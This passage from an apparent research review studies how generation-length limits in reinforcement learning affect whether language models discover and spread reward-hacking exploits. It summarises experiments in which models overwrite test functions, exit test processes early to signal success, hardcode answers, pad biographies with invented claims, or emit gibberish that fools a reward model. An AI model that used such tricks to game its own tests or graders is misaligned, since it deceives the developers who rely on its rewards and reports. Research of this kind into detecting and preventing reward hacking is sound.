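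Lyu and colleagues found a difference of this kind between hard and easy prompts. Early in training, the judges that could be fooled accepted 19% to 23% of responses on hard problems and 61% to 67% on easy ones. An accepted exploit had an advantage of 1.7 to 2.0 on hard problems and 0.7 to 0.8 on easy ones. All the exploitation occurred in runs on hard problems, and even patterns with an exposure of 9.4 did not spread on easy ones. The two sets of problems also had different mixes of sources, so difficulty may not explain the whole gap. If difficulty explains most of the gap, a tight length limit could have the same effect on easy prompts by lowering their pass rate.

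The same paper notes that a pattern gains on average only if the judge accepts it more often than the model's other responses. Under a length limit, an attempt must also finish. In the example, the two exploits earn the same number of rewards at 4,000 tokens, but the long one also fails in 80% of attempts, and the update penalises those failures. Its average advantage per attempt is only about +0.2, compared with +2.4 for the short exploit, and would become negative if more than roughly 20% of all rollouts passed. A limit can therefore suppress an exploit that sometimes fits, if the exploit fails more often than the average rollout and the code scores cut-off rollouts as failures.

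### Measure how many tokens an exploit needs

F(T) describes exploits as the model writes them now. The model may be able to complete the same exploit in far fewer tokens, and a method called TRACE can help to estimate how many. Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2025), in *Is it Thinking or Cheating?*, developed it to detect reward hacking that a model's written reasoning conceals. It works as follows:

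1. Take a rollout and cut its reasoning at successive points, such as after 10%, 20% and 30%.
2. At each point, end the reasoning and force the model to answer immediately.
3. Score the forced answers. The researchers averaged five answers per point for mathematics, and for code used the share of tests that one answer passed.
4. Plot the average reward against the share of reasoning kept, and measure the area under the curve.

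A high score means the model could have earned the reward early in its reasoning. A response counts as hacking if it scores above the average for the model before reinforcement learning. In one task, the prompt contains the correct answer disguised as a problem number. A trained model wrote what looked like careful reasoning, reached a different number and then "corrected" itself to the leaked answer. When forced to answer early, it could already give the leaked answer. The length of the written reasoning didn't separate models that hacked from those that didn't.

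The TRACE score is based on fractions of the reasoning, but a length limit is set in tokens. To convert between them, a developer could find the first point at which forced answers usually pass, count the tokens up to there and add the length of the answer. Suppose a rollout has 1,800 tokens of reasoning and a 200-token answer, and forced answers pass from the 10% mark onwards. The full rollout is 2,000 tokens, but the exploit needs only about 380. A 1,000-token limit therefore excludes the exploit only while the model keeps writing the other 1,620 tokens, which a developer would miss by looking only at the length of finished rollouts.

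This estimate needs examples of the exploit, perhaps from a small trial run. Forcing an immediate answer works only if the exploit is in the answer. For more complex exploits, Wang, Joshi and colleagues suggest making the model finish its reasoning quickly instead.

*BenchShield* (2026) examined 456 agent runs and found reward hacking in 314 of them, typically mid-run, after legitimate work. That work also counts toward the generation limit, so an estimate of the exploit's length has to start from the beginning of the rollout. Starting from the first suspicious command would make the estimate much too short.

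### Depth is not length

An exploit can be hard to think of but take few tokens to carry out. An experiment by Wang, Joshi and colleagues helps separate difficulty from length. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems whose prompts contained a hint that revealed the answer. In one version, the hint was the answer itself. In three others, the model had to calculate the answer from the hint in one, two or three steps, so 12 might appear as 3×3+3.

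With the direct hint, the model earned nearly the maximum reward within a few training steps. Each additional calculation step in the hint delayed this, but the model eventually reached nearly the same reward in all four versions. Cut-offs probably explain little of the delay, because the mathematics runs capped responses at 1,024 tokens and a few small sums take perhaps a few dozen. More likely, the model used the harder hints less often at first or made more mistakes with them. In the formula, the extra steps would then have lowered q or the acceptance rate while F(T) stayed close to 1.

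*Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) varied depth for agents playing games by hiding a file containing the solution at six levels of difficulty. At the easiest level, the prompt gave the file's location. At intermediate levels, the agent had to search through folders with decoy files, and at the hardest it also had to decrypt the file with a key stored elsewhere. Agents hacked less when the exploit was harder. Deeper exploits do require more commands here, so a limit on turns might have a similar effect. However, the agents were not trained on these games, so the result is not direct evidence about discovery in training.

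The number of tokens per step also varies a great deal. In *How Well do LLMs Compress Their Own Chain-of-Thought?*, Lee, Che and Peng (2025) gave models mathematics questions with 31 different instructions for writing their reasoning. On one benchmark, GPT-4o got 81% right with an average of 586 tokens when asked to think step by step, and 79% right with 189 tokens when told not to use proper grammar. A limit of 300 tokens would cut off many of the step-by-step answers but few of the shorter ones.

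A length limit thus works poorly against exploits that need one clever idea and little text, but better against those that need a lot of text even once the model has the idea, such as inventing a test suite.

### The model adapts to the limit

An estimate of F(T) made before training may soon be out of date. Wang, Yu and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model using ordinary GRPO with a 4,000-token limit and no length penalty. In tests on five mathematics benchmarks with an 8,000-token limit, its average response had shrunk from 5,118 tokens to 3,775, slightly shorter than with ThinkPrune, a method that shortens reasoning by tightening the limit in stages. Accuracy was about one percentage point higher at the best checkpoint than before training, but became unstable and declined later in training.

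*Batched Contextual Reinforcement II* (2026) reports similar shortening in an 8-billion-parameter model that solved several problems within a shared token budget. The limit stayed fixed, but average length fell by 26.7%, from 6,867 tokens in the first 50 steps to 5,034 in the last 50, while the accuracy reward rose from 0.142 to 0.509.

Neither experiment measured exploits, but if exploits shorten as honest solutions do, some that don't fit at first will fit later. A 26.7% reduction would shorten the 5,000-token exploit in the earlier example to about 3,700 tokens, which is within the 4,000-token limit. This could happen even if no complete exploit had ever earned a reward, because training on honest solutions can make all of the model's writing more concise.

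A model can also produce short versions of an exploit while its average response is still long. *ExpThink* (2026) tracked the shortest correct answer seen so far for each mathematics problem. Over about 55 training steps, the average of these records fell from 5,500 tokens to about 1,000, while the average length of all responses fell only from 8,000 to 6,300. Part of the drop in the records is automatic, since a record for shortness can't get longer. But discovery depends on the shortest version rather than the average, because one short version is enough to earn a reward, and training can then make it more common.

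There are limits to how far a model can compress its work. Lee and colleagues found that most questions had a threshold length, below which the model usually failed and above which it usually succeeded. The best threshold for each question correctly classified roughly 90% or more of the results for each model and benchmark. *Reasoning about Reasoning* (2026) proves minimum lengths for some problems in a simplified mathematical model of reasoning. For example, the number of reasoning tokens needed to decide whether one point in a network can be reached from another must grow at least in proportion to the number of connections. A generation limit below such a minimum should continue to exclude an exploit after training, but a limit that is only below the exploit's current length may not.

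### Exploits cluster on particular prompts

The discovery formula treats rollouts as independent draws with the same rate, but some prompts lead to an exploit much more often than others. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, studied repeated attempts at solving mathematics problems and at getting models to answer harmful requests. For each problem, the chance that every attempt fails fell exponentially with the number of attempts, as the formula predicts. Averaged over all problems, it usually fell much more slowly, because a few problems had extremely low success rates. *More Bang for the Buck* (2026) gives the average chance of at least one success in k attempts per prompt as 1 − E[(1 − p)^k], where p is the success rate for a prompt and E is the average over prompts. Using the average rate in the discovery formula overestimates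 this chance.

Suppose the 0.09% base rate comes entirely from one prompt in 100, where the model uses the exploit 9% of the time. A training step of 16 prompts with 16 rollouts each still contains 0.23 exploits on average, but the chance that it contains at least one is about 12%, compared with 21% if all prompts had the same rate. The first exploit therefore takes nearly twice as long to appear, and when it does, the rollouts for that prompt often contain more than one.

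Clustering also makes a single F(T) as misleading as an average share of cut-off rollouts. It is safer to estimate q, F(T) and the honest pass rate for each group of similar prompts, then add up the expected exploits across groups.

Exploit rates change after the first exploit is rewarded. Deng and colleagues found that reinforcing hacks on one prompt could increase hacking on others, and that some prompts had much more influence than others. How hacking spreads therefore depends partly on which prompts happen to produce the early exploits. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, also saw the start of hacking vary between runs, and trained each run long enough for the behaviour to settle. Even real training runs are an imprecise guide to when hacking will start. When Deng and colleagues used five runs to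 predict the median onset of five more with identical settings, the average error was 24%.

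## Check whether the model had to discover the exploit

A length limit can't prevent a model from discovering an exploit it already knew before reinforcement learning began. Prior knowledge raises the exploit's base rate and also shortens it, because the model doesn't have to use tokens working out how the grader operates. In the earlier example, the model needed 5,000 tokens to replace run_tests(), including a long stretch of reasoning about how the tests run. A model that had seen the trick before might write the replacement after a few hundred tokens, so a 4,000-token limit wouldn't cut it off.

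A model can learn about exploits from example solutions that contain them, documents that describe them, prompts that hint at them, or pretraining, the initial stage in which it learns from a large body of text.

### Example solutions that contain exploits

Before reinforcement learning, developers often fine-tune a model to imitate example answers written by a stronger one. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when a few of those answers contain cheating. In its task, the model must combine given numbers into an arithmetic expression that equals a target. The model receives one file with the numbers, the target and a blank for the expression, and another with the function that checks the answer. It must return both files, so it can edit either.

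The main training reward depends on whether the returned solution passes the returned test. A separate check, not used in training, compares the expression with the original numbers and target. A rollout that passes the test but fails this check is a reward hack. Because the check is simple arithmetic, the researchers could measure hacking exactly, without a judge.

The example answers came from OpenAI's o4-mini, and only the 15,599 that passed the tests were kept. About 1.2% of these, or roughly 190, were hacks that nobody had asked for. o4-mini sometimes cheated when it couldn't find a solution, and filtering by test results can't remove an answer that rewrites the test.

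When the researchers applied GRPO to eight models without this fine-tuning, only Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B learned to hack. They then fine-tuned the others and trained them again. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B started reinforcement learning with hacking rates near zero and finished above 96%. Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.2-3B stayed below 20%, and Llama-3.1-8B hardly hacked.

The most convincing evidence is a control run with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, in which the researchers removed the hacks from the fine-tuning data and repeated the same reinforcement learning. Hacking stayed near zero, and the model's honest success rate reached about 78%. The reported maximum length was 2,048 tokens throughout, so the limit can't explain the difference.

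The share of hacks in the data may matter more than their number. In another experiment, the researchers fixed the fine-tuning set at 2,000 examples and made 5%, 10% or 20% of them hacks. Llama-3.2-3B reached a hacking rate of about 80% in all three cases, even though the 5% version contained only 100 hacks, fewer than the larger dataset. Two other 3-billion-parameter models levelled off at 19% and 40% when 5% of the examples were hacks, and at roughly 45% to 52% when the share was higher.

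The examples also seem to have influenced which exploit the model learned. When the fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct hacked, it nearly always rewrote the test to accept anything. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which learned to hack through reinforcement learning alone, always changed the target instead. The models also differ in size, so the examples may not be the only cause.

The two exploits also use tokens differently. Rewriting the test shortens the answer, because an honest answer has to copy out the whole checking function while the rewritten test can simply return "True". In a published rollout, the 3-billion-parameter model changed the target after an honest attempt failed. It tried three expressions for a target of 57, got 175 with the last, and changed the target to 175. For this exploit, the limit has to leave room for both the failed attempt and the edit, and 2,048 tokens was evidently enough.

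### Documents and prompts that describe exploits

Some researchers supply exploits on purpose. MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic did so in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), which examined how models behave elsewhere after learning to hack. Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, adapted the method to study whether hacking spreads from one coding agent to another. They used three exploits from the Anthropic study:

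- ending the test process early with a code that signals success
- returning an object that counts as equal to anything
- adding a configuration file that makes failed tests appear as passes

In one version of the experiment, the prompt described all three exploits. In the other, the researchers continued pretraining four open models on about 47,000 synthetic documents, which Claude had written from seven statements that described the exploits and called them misaligned. The models then went through ordinary instruction training, with mentions of the exploits filtered out, followed by 500 steps of GRPO with a prompt that didn't mention hacking.

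All four models learned to hack in both versions. When the prompt described the exploits but also prohibited them, hacking started later and was somewhat less common. In the document version, Gemma-3-12B and Llama-3.1-8B mostly ended the test process early, while Qwen2.5-Coder-14B exploited the configuration file most often. They had all trained on the same documents, so the choice of exploit must depend partly on the model.

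This design is useful for studying what follows from hacking, but it can't show whether a length limit would stop a model from finding an exploit by itself. Suppose someone repeated the experiment with limits of 1,000 and 16,000 tokens and found more hacking at 16,000. Extra room for exploration would be an unlikely explanation, since the model had already learned about all three exploits. The difference would more likely come from amplification, for example because the model finished more exploits or because the training code handled cut-off rollouts differently. Few exploits would need the extra room, though, because Gemma's solution was usually just the call that ends the process and the prompt asked for brief reasoning. Hu and colleagues list no length limit among their reinforcement learning settings.

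A seeded run can still give some evidence about exploits that the researchers didn't supply. The Qwen models also learned to hardcode the answers to test cases, which wasn't one of the three supplied exploits. The stricter checker used the same test inputs, so it counted these answers as genuine solutions. Anyone comparing limits in such a setup should count hardcoding separately.

Prompts can also hint at an exploit. The run_tests() prompt only names the function. In a second environment built by Deng and colleagues, the prompt asks for "the most minimalist" code and says it should pass the visible examples. The flawed check runs only those examples, so the prompt nearly recommends the exploit.

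A single sentence in the prompt can greatly change how often a model hacks. Khalifa and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B with a prompt explaining that the model could override the test. Both models hacked in nearly 100% of rollouts during training, but almost never when evaluated without the explanation. A base rate therefore applies only to the prompt used to measure it.

### What the model brings from pretraining

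A model may also know an exploit from pretraining, since public code and documentation explain how test frameworks work. Developers usually can't search the pretraining data of a model they downloaded, so they have to infer what it knows from its behaviour. The two models that hacked in Countdown-Code without fine-tuning may have had relevant knowledge or habits that the other six lacked, but the experiment doesn't identify them.

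Some exploits remain rare after pretraining. Before Lyu and colleagues fine-tuned their mathematics model on 14 answer patterns that fool a judge, only 19 of its 174,760 responses matched any of them. All three runs from the fine-tuned model led to hacking within 300 steps, but none of the three matching control runs from a model fine-tuned without the patterns did. The patterns are short enough to fit easily within the length limit, so the limit doesn't explain the lack of hacking in the control runs.

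### When the model can exploit a flaw but rarely does

EleutherAI's testbed, djinn, shows that a model can make little use of an exploit that is available to it. The first version had about 750 coding problems and 26 types of exploit. The exploits ranged from trivial ones, such as adding a particular string as a comment, to hard ones, such as altering the inputs from which the checker would later compute the expected answers. Each problem description contained a clue to the exploit, disguised as a specification, a log or an error message.

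The models hardly learned to hack unless asked to, even with these clues. Most were Qwen 3 models with 8 or 14 billion parameters. In one published run, the measure of hacking rose about five times more slowly than the reward. Even that measure overstates the hacking, because it counted many genuine attempts with bugs that the weak tests had missed.

EleutherAI then fine-tuned Qwen 3 32B and OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS 20B on 371 examples of 13 exploit types and tested them on 13 other types. When the prompt asked for exploits, each model found about 35% of them. Without that request, GPT-OSS still used exploits in about 25% of cases, but Qwen used them in fewer than 5%.

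The two models were about equally able to find exploits when asked, so the gap when they weren't asked probably reflects how often each one tries. We can estimate this roughly by assuming that a model always attempts an exploit when asked, and that its attempts succeed equally often when it isn't asked. Qwen then attempted an exploit in at most 5 ÷ 35, or about 14%, of the unprompted cases, and GPT-OSS in about 71%. Even if a higher length limit made every attempt succeed, Qwen's rate would rise only to 14%, still below the 25% that GPT-OSS had already reached. The rate could go higher if more room to reason also made Qwen more likely to try exploiting the checker.

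The post gives no length limit for these experiments. EleutherAI planned to continue with reinforcement learning on GPT-OSS 20B, but its later study used fine-tuning instead, partly because of compatibility problems in its training software. The 3,072-token maximum in that study applied to fine-tuning examples, not rollouts.

In the later study, 35 of GPT-OSS's 56 exploits at an early checkpoint came with no words such as "exploit", "cheat" or "bypass" in the reasoning. At a later checkpoint, this was true of only 32 out of 192. EleutherAI describes the early exploits as looking accidental. However, a keyword search can miss reasoning in other words, and the model was learning from examples of other exploits rather than through reinforcement learning. If early exploits in reinforcement learning are also accidental, they don't depend on the model thinking about the grader, so a short limit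 won't prevent them by restricting that thinking.

The study also found that after fine-tuning on exploits, GPT-OSS often began to reason about the exploit within its first four words. Qwen models generally didn't do so until at least halfway through their reasoning, sometimes more than 1,000 words in. The same limit could cut off Qwen before it reached the exploit and leave GPT-OSS unaffected. A developer therefore can't assume that an exploit length measured on one model applies to another.

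### Measure the starting model

Sampling the model before reinforcement learning can show whether knowledge, inclination or length is holding back an exploit. The procedure is:

1. Take the exact checkpoint from which reinforcement learning will start, after all fine-tuning. Use the training prompts, sampling settings and reasoning mode.
2. Sample many rollouts under a limit well above any that the run might use.
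3. Repeat this with a request to find ways of passing without solving the task. If the model finds nothing, describe a known exploit in the prompt to see whether it can carry it out.
4. Identify the exploits, including attempts that failed.
5. For each exploit, record the total number of tokens and the point at which the model first mentions or starts to write it.

The number of samples needed depends on the purpose. Lyu and colleagues took 16 samples on each of 250 problems for each difficulty level, or 4,000 per level, about 5% of the rollouts in one of their training runs. This was enough to rank patterns they had deliberately made common. Deng and colleagues wanted a separate rate for every prompt, so they took 1,024 samples on each of 992 problems, or about a million. To use less compute, one can spread the first samples over many prompts, then take more on the prompts where exploits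 appear.

Ruling out an exploit takes far more samples. A developer would need about 230,000 samples without an exploit to be 95% confident that a run of 76,800 rollouts, a third as many, would contain fewer than one exploit on average.

Honest bugs can make a flawed checker and a strict one give different results, so a difference alone doesn't identify an exploit. Hu and colleagues counted a hack only if the code contained a known exploit, passed the flawed checker and failed the strict one. They inspected 400 of the resulting cases by hand and confirmed that all were hacks. This rule is reliable for the cases it catches, but it misses unknown exploits and exploits attached to a correct solution. Deng and colleagues include some of the cases with correct solutions, labeling a rollout a hack if the model solves the puzzle but also writes a run_tests() function that would accept a wrong answer.

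The results with and without the request can then be read together:

| Without the request | With the request | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Exploits are common | Exploits are common | The model knows the exploit and tends to use it. A limit helps only if it cuts off the exploit itself. |
| Exploits are rare, at any length | Exploits are common | The model is able but not inclined. Changes to the prompt or fine-tuning data probably matter more than the limit. |
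| Exploits are rare and mostly long | Exploits are common and much shorter | The model takes a long time to reach the idea. A limit may delay discovery. |
| Exploits are absent | Exploits are rare or very long | The exploit is hard for this model. A limit may keep it out for now. |

A limit provides the least dependable protection in the third case. Suppose that 40,000 ordinary samples contain 20 exploits, five of which finish within 4,000 tokens. With the request, 300 out of 1,000 samples contain the exploit, and 280 of those finish within 4,000 tokens. For ordinary rollouts, F(4,000) is 25%, so with 256 rollouts per step, a 4,000-token limit reduces completed exploits from about one every eight steps to one every 31. But about 93% of the requested exploits fit within the same limit. A hint in a revised prompt, or a few hacks in a new fine-tuning set, could therefore remove most of the limit's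 effect, because the model would no longer have to discover the exploit. The developer should repeat the measurement after any such change, even if the limit stays the same.

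## Compare the estimate with what training runs have shown

No published study appears to have trained the same model on the same task under several length limits and counted the exploits under each. Two recent papers that looked likely to include such a test do not. Deng and colleagues varied many training settings, but not the length limit. Wong, Engels and Nanda trained in three environments for *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, a November 2026 follow-up to the original run_tests() experiment. Each environment has its own fixed length limit, and the model's reasoning mode is off in all three.

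The closest evidence therefore comes from experiments that changed something else, such as problem difficulty or whether the model reasons before answering. These experiments can still test parts of the estimate.

### A short exploit under a short limit

The original experiment trained Qwen3-4B for 200 steps of 256 rollouts under a 1,536-token limit. The model began to overwrite the tests regularly after about 80 to 100 steps. In the final evaluation, it passed by overwriting them about 79% of the time, and another 14% of the time it solved the puzzle but replaced the test function anyway. The untrained model and a model trained on the same puzzles without the flaw both hacked about 0% of the time.

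The model clearly found this exploit despite the limit. At the base rate of 0.09%, it would probably have tried the exploit within the first 13 steps, and about 18 times by step 80. Some of those attempts would have failed, but training probably spent most of the time before onset amplifying the exploit rather than discovering it.

If a tighter limit had cut off half of the exploit rollouts, the model would have had a 95% chance of completing one by step 26 instead of step 13, still long before onset. Amplification would probably have slowed too. If the time to onset is inversely proportional to exposure, as Lyu and colleagues found for answer patterns that fool a judge, onset would have moved to between steps 160 and 200. The run ended at step 200, so a developer could have wrongly concluded that the limit prevented the exploit.

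The follow-up repeated the coding experiment ten times with the same limit, for 400 steps each. Wong and colleagues count a run as hacking once exploits outnumber correct answers, and all ten runs without a monitor reached that point. Nobody had fine-tuned the model on exploits or mentioned them in the prompt.

The other two environments have lower limits. In one, the model answers patients' medical questions in at most 1,024 tokens, and a wrong answer earns half the reward if it agrees with a diagnosis the patient suggested. In the other, the model writes a one-paragraph biography in at most 512 tokens, and the reward gives double weight to detail. The model learned to exploit both. Comparing the three limits wouldn't be informative, because the tasks and rewards also differ.

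The biography exploit consists of writing more, because the detail score increases with each factual claim, true or false, up to 15 claims. Training raised the average score from 0.30 to 0.96, or from four or five claims to more than 14. Meanwhile, the share of claims supported by Wikipedia fell from 23% to 11%. If a claim takes about 20 tokens, 15 of them take about 300, which fits easily within the limit. A limit of 150 tokens would leave room for only seven or eight claims, but it wouldn't stop the model from inventing them. The scoring procedure can extract claims from an incomplete paragraph, so a cut-off biography can still earn a reward, while a cut-off program usually can't.

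Some of the exploits that spread most easily are very short. Deng and colleagues estimated how strongly a hack on one prompt increases hacking on others, in the environment where the flawed check runs only the visible examples. They show programs from the three most influential prompts. One returns the right number for three particular grid sizes and 0 for everything else. Another, for a puzzle about the minimum number of steps, returns 0 if the input is 1 and otherwise returns the input. The third reverses some strings and joins them. A length limit that leaves room for an honest solution would not truncate any of these programs. However, the prompt in that environment asks for minimal code, so long exploits were unlikely to appear among the most influential examples.

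### Honest successes slow the spread

A tight limit might also help a short exploit by cutting off the honest solutions that compete with it. Wong and colleagues varied the number of honest successes by changing the problems rather than the length limit. They built three training sets of 992 puzzles, on which the untrained model scored 20%, 38% and 49%.

All runs on the hardest set led to hacking, compared with 60% on the easiest set, where hacking also began about 70 steps later. Extending the runs on the easiest set from 400 to 800 steps hardly changed the amount of hacking, so the easier puzzles had prevented it in some runs rather than just delaying it.

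GRPO's advantage formula implies a difference in this direction. If every puzzle had its set's average pass rate, a successful exploit in a group of 16 on the hardest set would appear alongside about three honest successes and have an advantage of about 1.7. On the easiest set, it would appear alongside about seven and have an advantage of about 1.0. Pass rates vary a lot between puzzles, so these figures are only a guide.

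Another comparison separates discovery from amplification. The researchers gave partial credit for each test passed instead of rewarding only programs that passed every test. Hacking took off slightly later, although the difference wasn't statistically significant. The first hack didn't come later, so the delay was between the first hack and the takeoff. The first 50 hacks received a smaller average advantage because the other rollouts in their groups had also earned some reward.

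A tight limit would lower the pass rate, whereas adding easier problems would raise it. Suppose that a new limit cuts off three out of five honest successes on the easiest set, but a do-nothing run_tests() still fits. The pass rate then falls from 49% to about 20%, the same as on the hardest set. If the pass rate determines how common hacking is, hacking should become about as common as on the hardest set. This is only a prediction, and it could be wrong because the two sets contain different puzzles and the model might recover some of the lost successes by learning to write shorter solutions.

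Deng and colleagues similarly found that training that began with easy prompts reached onset sooner than training in many other orders. They suggest that this order leaves the hard prompts for later, when exploits have already appeared and few honest successes compete with them. They also found that more rollouts per prompt could make onset earlier, presumably by giving the model more chances to sample a rare exploit. A higher length limit could have a similar effect on an exploit that often exceeds the limit, but not on one that takes a few lines.

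In two runs, one of which had no flaw to exploit, partial credit caused responses to suddenly grow longer until the limit cut off all of them. A model in this state can't finish an exploit either, so its low exploit rate would be misleading in a comparison between limits.

### Dropping exploits or penalising them

Training code can score a cut-off exploit as a failure or drop it from the update. The run_tests() experiments include a rough analogue of this choice for exploits that had finished. The researchers used perfect labels to identify each hack, then either subtracted reward for it or removed the rollout from its group.

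In the original experiment, the penalty kept hacking at about 0%. Removing the hacks left the rate at 0.9% and slowly rising. In the follow-up, hacking rose sharply in four of the ten runs that removed every hack, even though no complete hack contributed to the reward-based update. The labels covered only programs that overwrote the tests and failed the real tests. A program that overwrote the tests but solved the puzzle stayed in its group and earned a full reward, so training continued to reinforce overwriting.

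Overlong filtering could have the same weakness. If a model usually writes a long, wrong solution before overwriting the tests, the limit could cut off all of those rollouts. But any shorter rollout that solves the puzzle and also overwrites the tests would still teach the model to overwrite them. The analogy is imperfect because a limit selects rollouts by length rather than content, but it suggests that developers should count attempted exploits, including those attached to correct answers, before concluding that a limit has stopped a model from learning an exploit.

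### Reasoning mode is not the same as length

In *Language Models that Think, Chat Better*, Bhaskar, Ye and Chen (2025) tested whether reasoning changes how quickly a model exploits a flawed reward. They trained two versions of Llama-3.1-8B to answer ordinary chat requests, one that wrote a plan before answering and one that answered directly. A reward model, trained to predict which answers people prefer, scored the responses. The researchers added a bonus of 6.81 points, or half a standard deviation of the reward model's scores, whenever a response contained the word "absolutely".

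| Training step | Rollouts with the word, no reasoning | Rollouts with the word, reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3% | 1% |
| 40 | 3% | 15% |
| 70 | 19% | 96% |
| 100 | 95% | 96% |

The reasoning model exploited the bonus much sooner, although it had used the word less often at the start. By step 100 the two models were nearly equal. Reasoning would therefore appear to have a very large effect on hacking at step 70 and none at step 100. Wang, Joshi and colleagues saw a similar delay, and then nearly equal results, when they made a leaked answer harder to decode.

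This experiment doesn't show that longer rollouts lead to more exploitation, because both versions had the same maximum response length of 4,096 tokens and a single word fits under any limit. The gap came from how fast training amplified the word's use, not from whether the models discovered it. The listed settings give 64 prompts per step with eight rollouts each, or 512 rollouts. Even if only 1% of them contained the word, that would be about five rollouts, so both models almost certainly earned the bonus in the first step.

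This has several possible explanations. The two versions already differed before reinforcement learning began, because one had been fine-tuned on example answers with plans and the other on answers without them. The reasoning model may also have learned everything faster. In the paper's main experiments, models that reasoned scored 3 to 7 points higher on chat benchmarks than matched models that didn't. Or perhaps planning helps directly, since a plan to use an emphatic tone makes the model more likely to write "absolutely", and training can reinforce the plan along with the word. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations, and the results cover only one bonus word.

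Lowering the limit also removes a different part of a rollout than switching off reasoning does. It cuts off the end, where the answer is, while a model with reasoning switched off skips only the text before the answer. If a model plans at length, a tight limit could therefore eliminate the "absolutely" exploit by cutting off the answers that contain it, whereas switching off reasoning only delayed the exploit by about 30 steps.

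Reasoning may still influence which exploits a model learns. In models trained without the artificial bonus, Bhaskar and colleagues also measured how much each familiar sign of reward hacking had increased since fine-tuning.

| Change during reinforcement learning | No reasoning | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Length of answer | +166 words | +170 words |
| Bullet points per answer | +6.8 | +3.1 |
| Answers ending with a question to keep the user engaged | +18 points | +23 points |
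| Answers that praise themselves | +11 points | +22 points |

Both models' answers grew by about the same amount, so length doesn't explain why one began using bullet points and the other self-praise. A bulleted list is sometimes the best answer, so these features aren't always exploits. But the comparison still suggests that tracking a single exploit across settings can be misleading, because a drop in that exploit may mean that the model has switched to another.

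A longer rollout seems more likely to help when the model has to find an exploit by trying things. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* tested GPT-5 Codex, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 20 runs each. In each run, the agent played ten games of Wordle in a row and remembered the earlier games, with the solution hidden somewhere it could find. The agents often played several games before they first cheated, and after that they almost always cheated again. Stopping each run after two games would have missed many of these discoveries. Nobody trained the agents on this task, and two other models never cheated in this set-up, so the result only shows that some exploits take a long time to find.

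### An exploit that needs almost the whole limit

*Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* (Zhang, Huo and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest example of an exploit that depends on length. Language models handle tokens as numbers, and model families number their vocabularies differently. The researchers had Qwen3-8B write answers to chat requests, then converted its token numbers back into text with the vocabulary of a Llama-based reward model, which turned normal answers into nonsense. The reward model scored this text, and the researchers used GRPO to train Qwen3-8B to raise the score, with a generation limit of 2,048 tokens.

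After training, the model's nonsense scored 33.6 on average, compared with 17.5 for sensible answers from GPT-5. It outscored the GPT-5 answer to the same prompt 97.6% of the time. Random tokens averaged −3.4, so the high scores came from particular patterns the model learned in training rather than from nonsense in general.

The researchers then cut the finished responses at intervals of 256 tokens and scored each piece. Scores were negative for the shortest pieces and fluctuated at modest positive values for longer ones. The average was about 7 at 1,792 tokens, then jumped to above 30 at 2,048.

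Measured this way, the exploit needs more than 1,792 tokens. If success means beating the GPT-5 answers, almost none of these responses would count as successful exploits in the earlier formula under a 1,792-token limit. A developer might conclude that lowering the limit by an eighth would solve the problem.

That conclusion would go too far, because the model had trained only under the 2,048-token limit. Training rewarded only the complete response, so it didn't teach the model to make the first 1,792 tokens score well on their own. Under a lower limit, GRPO would have scored shorter responses from the first step and reinforced whichever of them did best. The model might have found a different pattern that works in 1,000 tokens, or it might have found nothing, and we can't determine which by cutting finished text.

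Something other than length might explain the jump. The last 256 tokens may contain a pattern that the reward model scores highly wherever it appears, or the score may depend on how the text ends. Removing 256 tokens from the middle and keeping the ending would test this. If the score stays high, the ending matters more than the total length. Zhang and colleagues tested the effect of length with only one reward model and one way of converting the tokens. Their other method, which shuffles the vocabulary at random, reached an even higher average of 43.8, but they don't report how its score changes with length.

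A reward model can score unfinished text, so a response that hits the limit doesn't automatically fail. The limit therefore excludes this exploit only if the shorter text scores badly. In a coding task, a limit usually excludes an exploit if it leaves the program incomplete.

### Models learn to fit the limit

Training under a tight limit changes how much a model writes. *ThinkPrune* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used such limits to shorten the output of reasoning models and make them cheaper to run. It trained three models with GRPO on 2,470 competition mathematics problems. A correct answer within the limit earned a reward of 1, everything else earned 0, and the prompt included the limit. In the staged version, the limit fell from 4,000 tokens to 3,000 and then 2,000.

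The table gives averages over four mathematics benchmarks, on which the models could write up to 32,768 tokens. As an illustration, the last column shows how long the 5,000-token exploit from the earlier coding example would be if it shrank in the same proportion as the model's average response.

| Model | Tokens before | After 4,000 limit | After 3,000 | After 2,000 | Accuracy before and after | 5,000-token exploit |
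|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 10,355 | 5,232 | 4,062 | 3,574 | 56.8%, 57.4% | about 1,730 |
| DeepScaleR-1.5B | 5,914 | 4,037 | 3,741 | 3,370 | 65.7%, 63.2% | about 2,850 |
| QwQ-32B | 8,763 | 5,300 | 4,936 | 4,494 | 85.6%, 82.4% | about 2,560 |

With the first model, the exploit wouldn't fit at the start of training. It would take about 2,530 tokens by the end of the first stage, which fits within both that stage's limit and the next one, and about 1,960 by the end of the second, just short enough for the final limit of 2,000. The exploit would therefore fit from some point in the first stage onwards, even as the limit fell. With the other two models, it would eventually fit within 4,000 tokens but not within the final limit.

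Lowering the limit in stages could allow an exploit that an immediate cut to the same limit would exclude. When Hou and colleagues trained the first model directly under a 2,000-token limit, its average response fell only to 4,650 tokens, compared with 3,574 when they lowered the limit in stages. With the smaller reduction, the exploit would still take about 2,250 tokens, which is over the limit.

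These figures probably overstate the shortening in an ordinary run, because after each stage the researchers chose the checkpoint with the shortest responses among those whose accuracy had fallen by no more than a tenth. But Wang, Yu and colleagues found that models also shorten their responses under a fixed limit without this selection.

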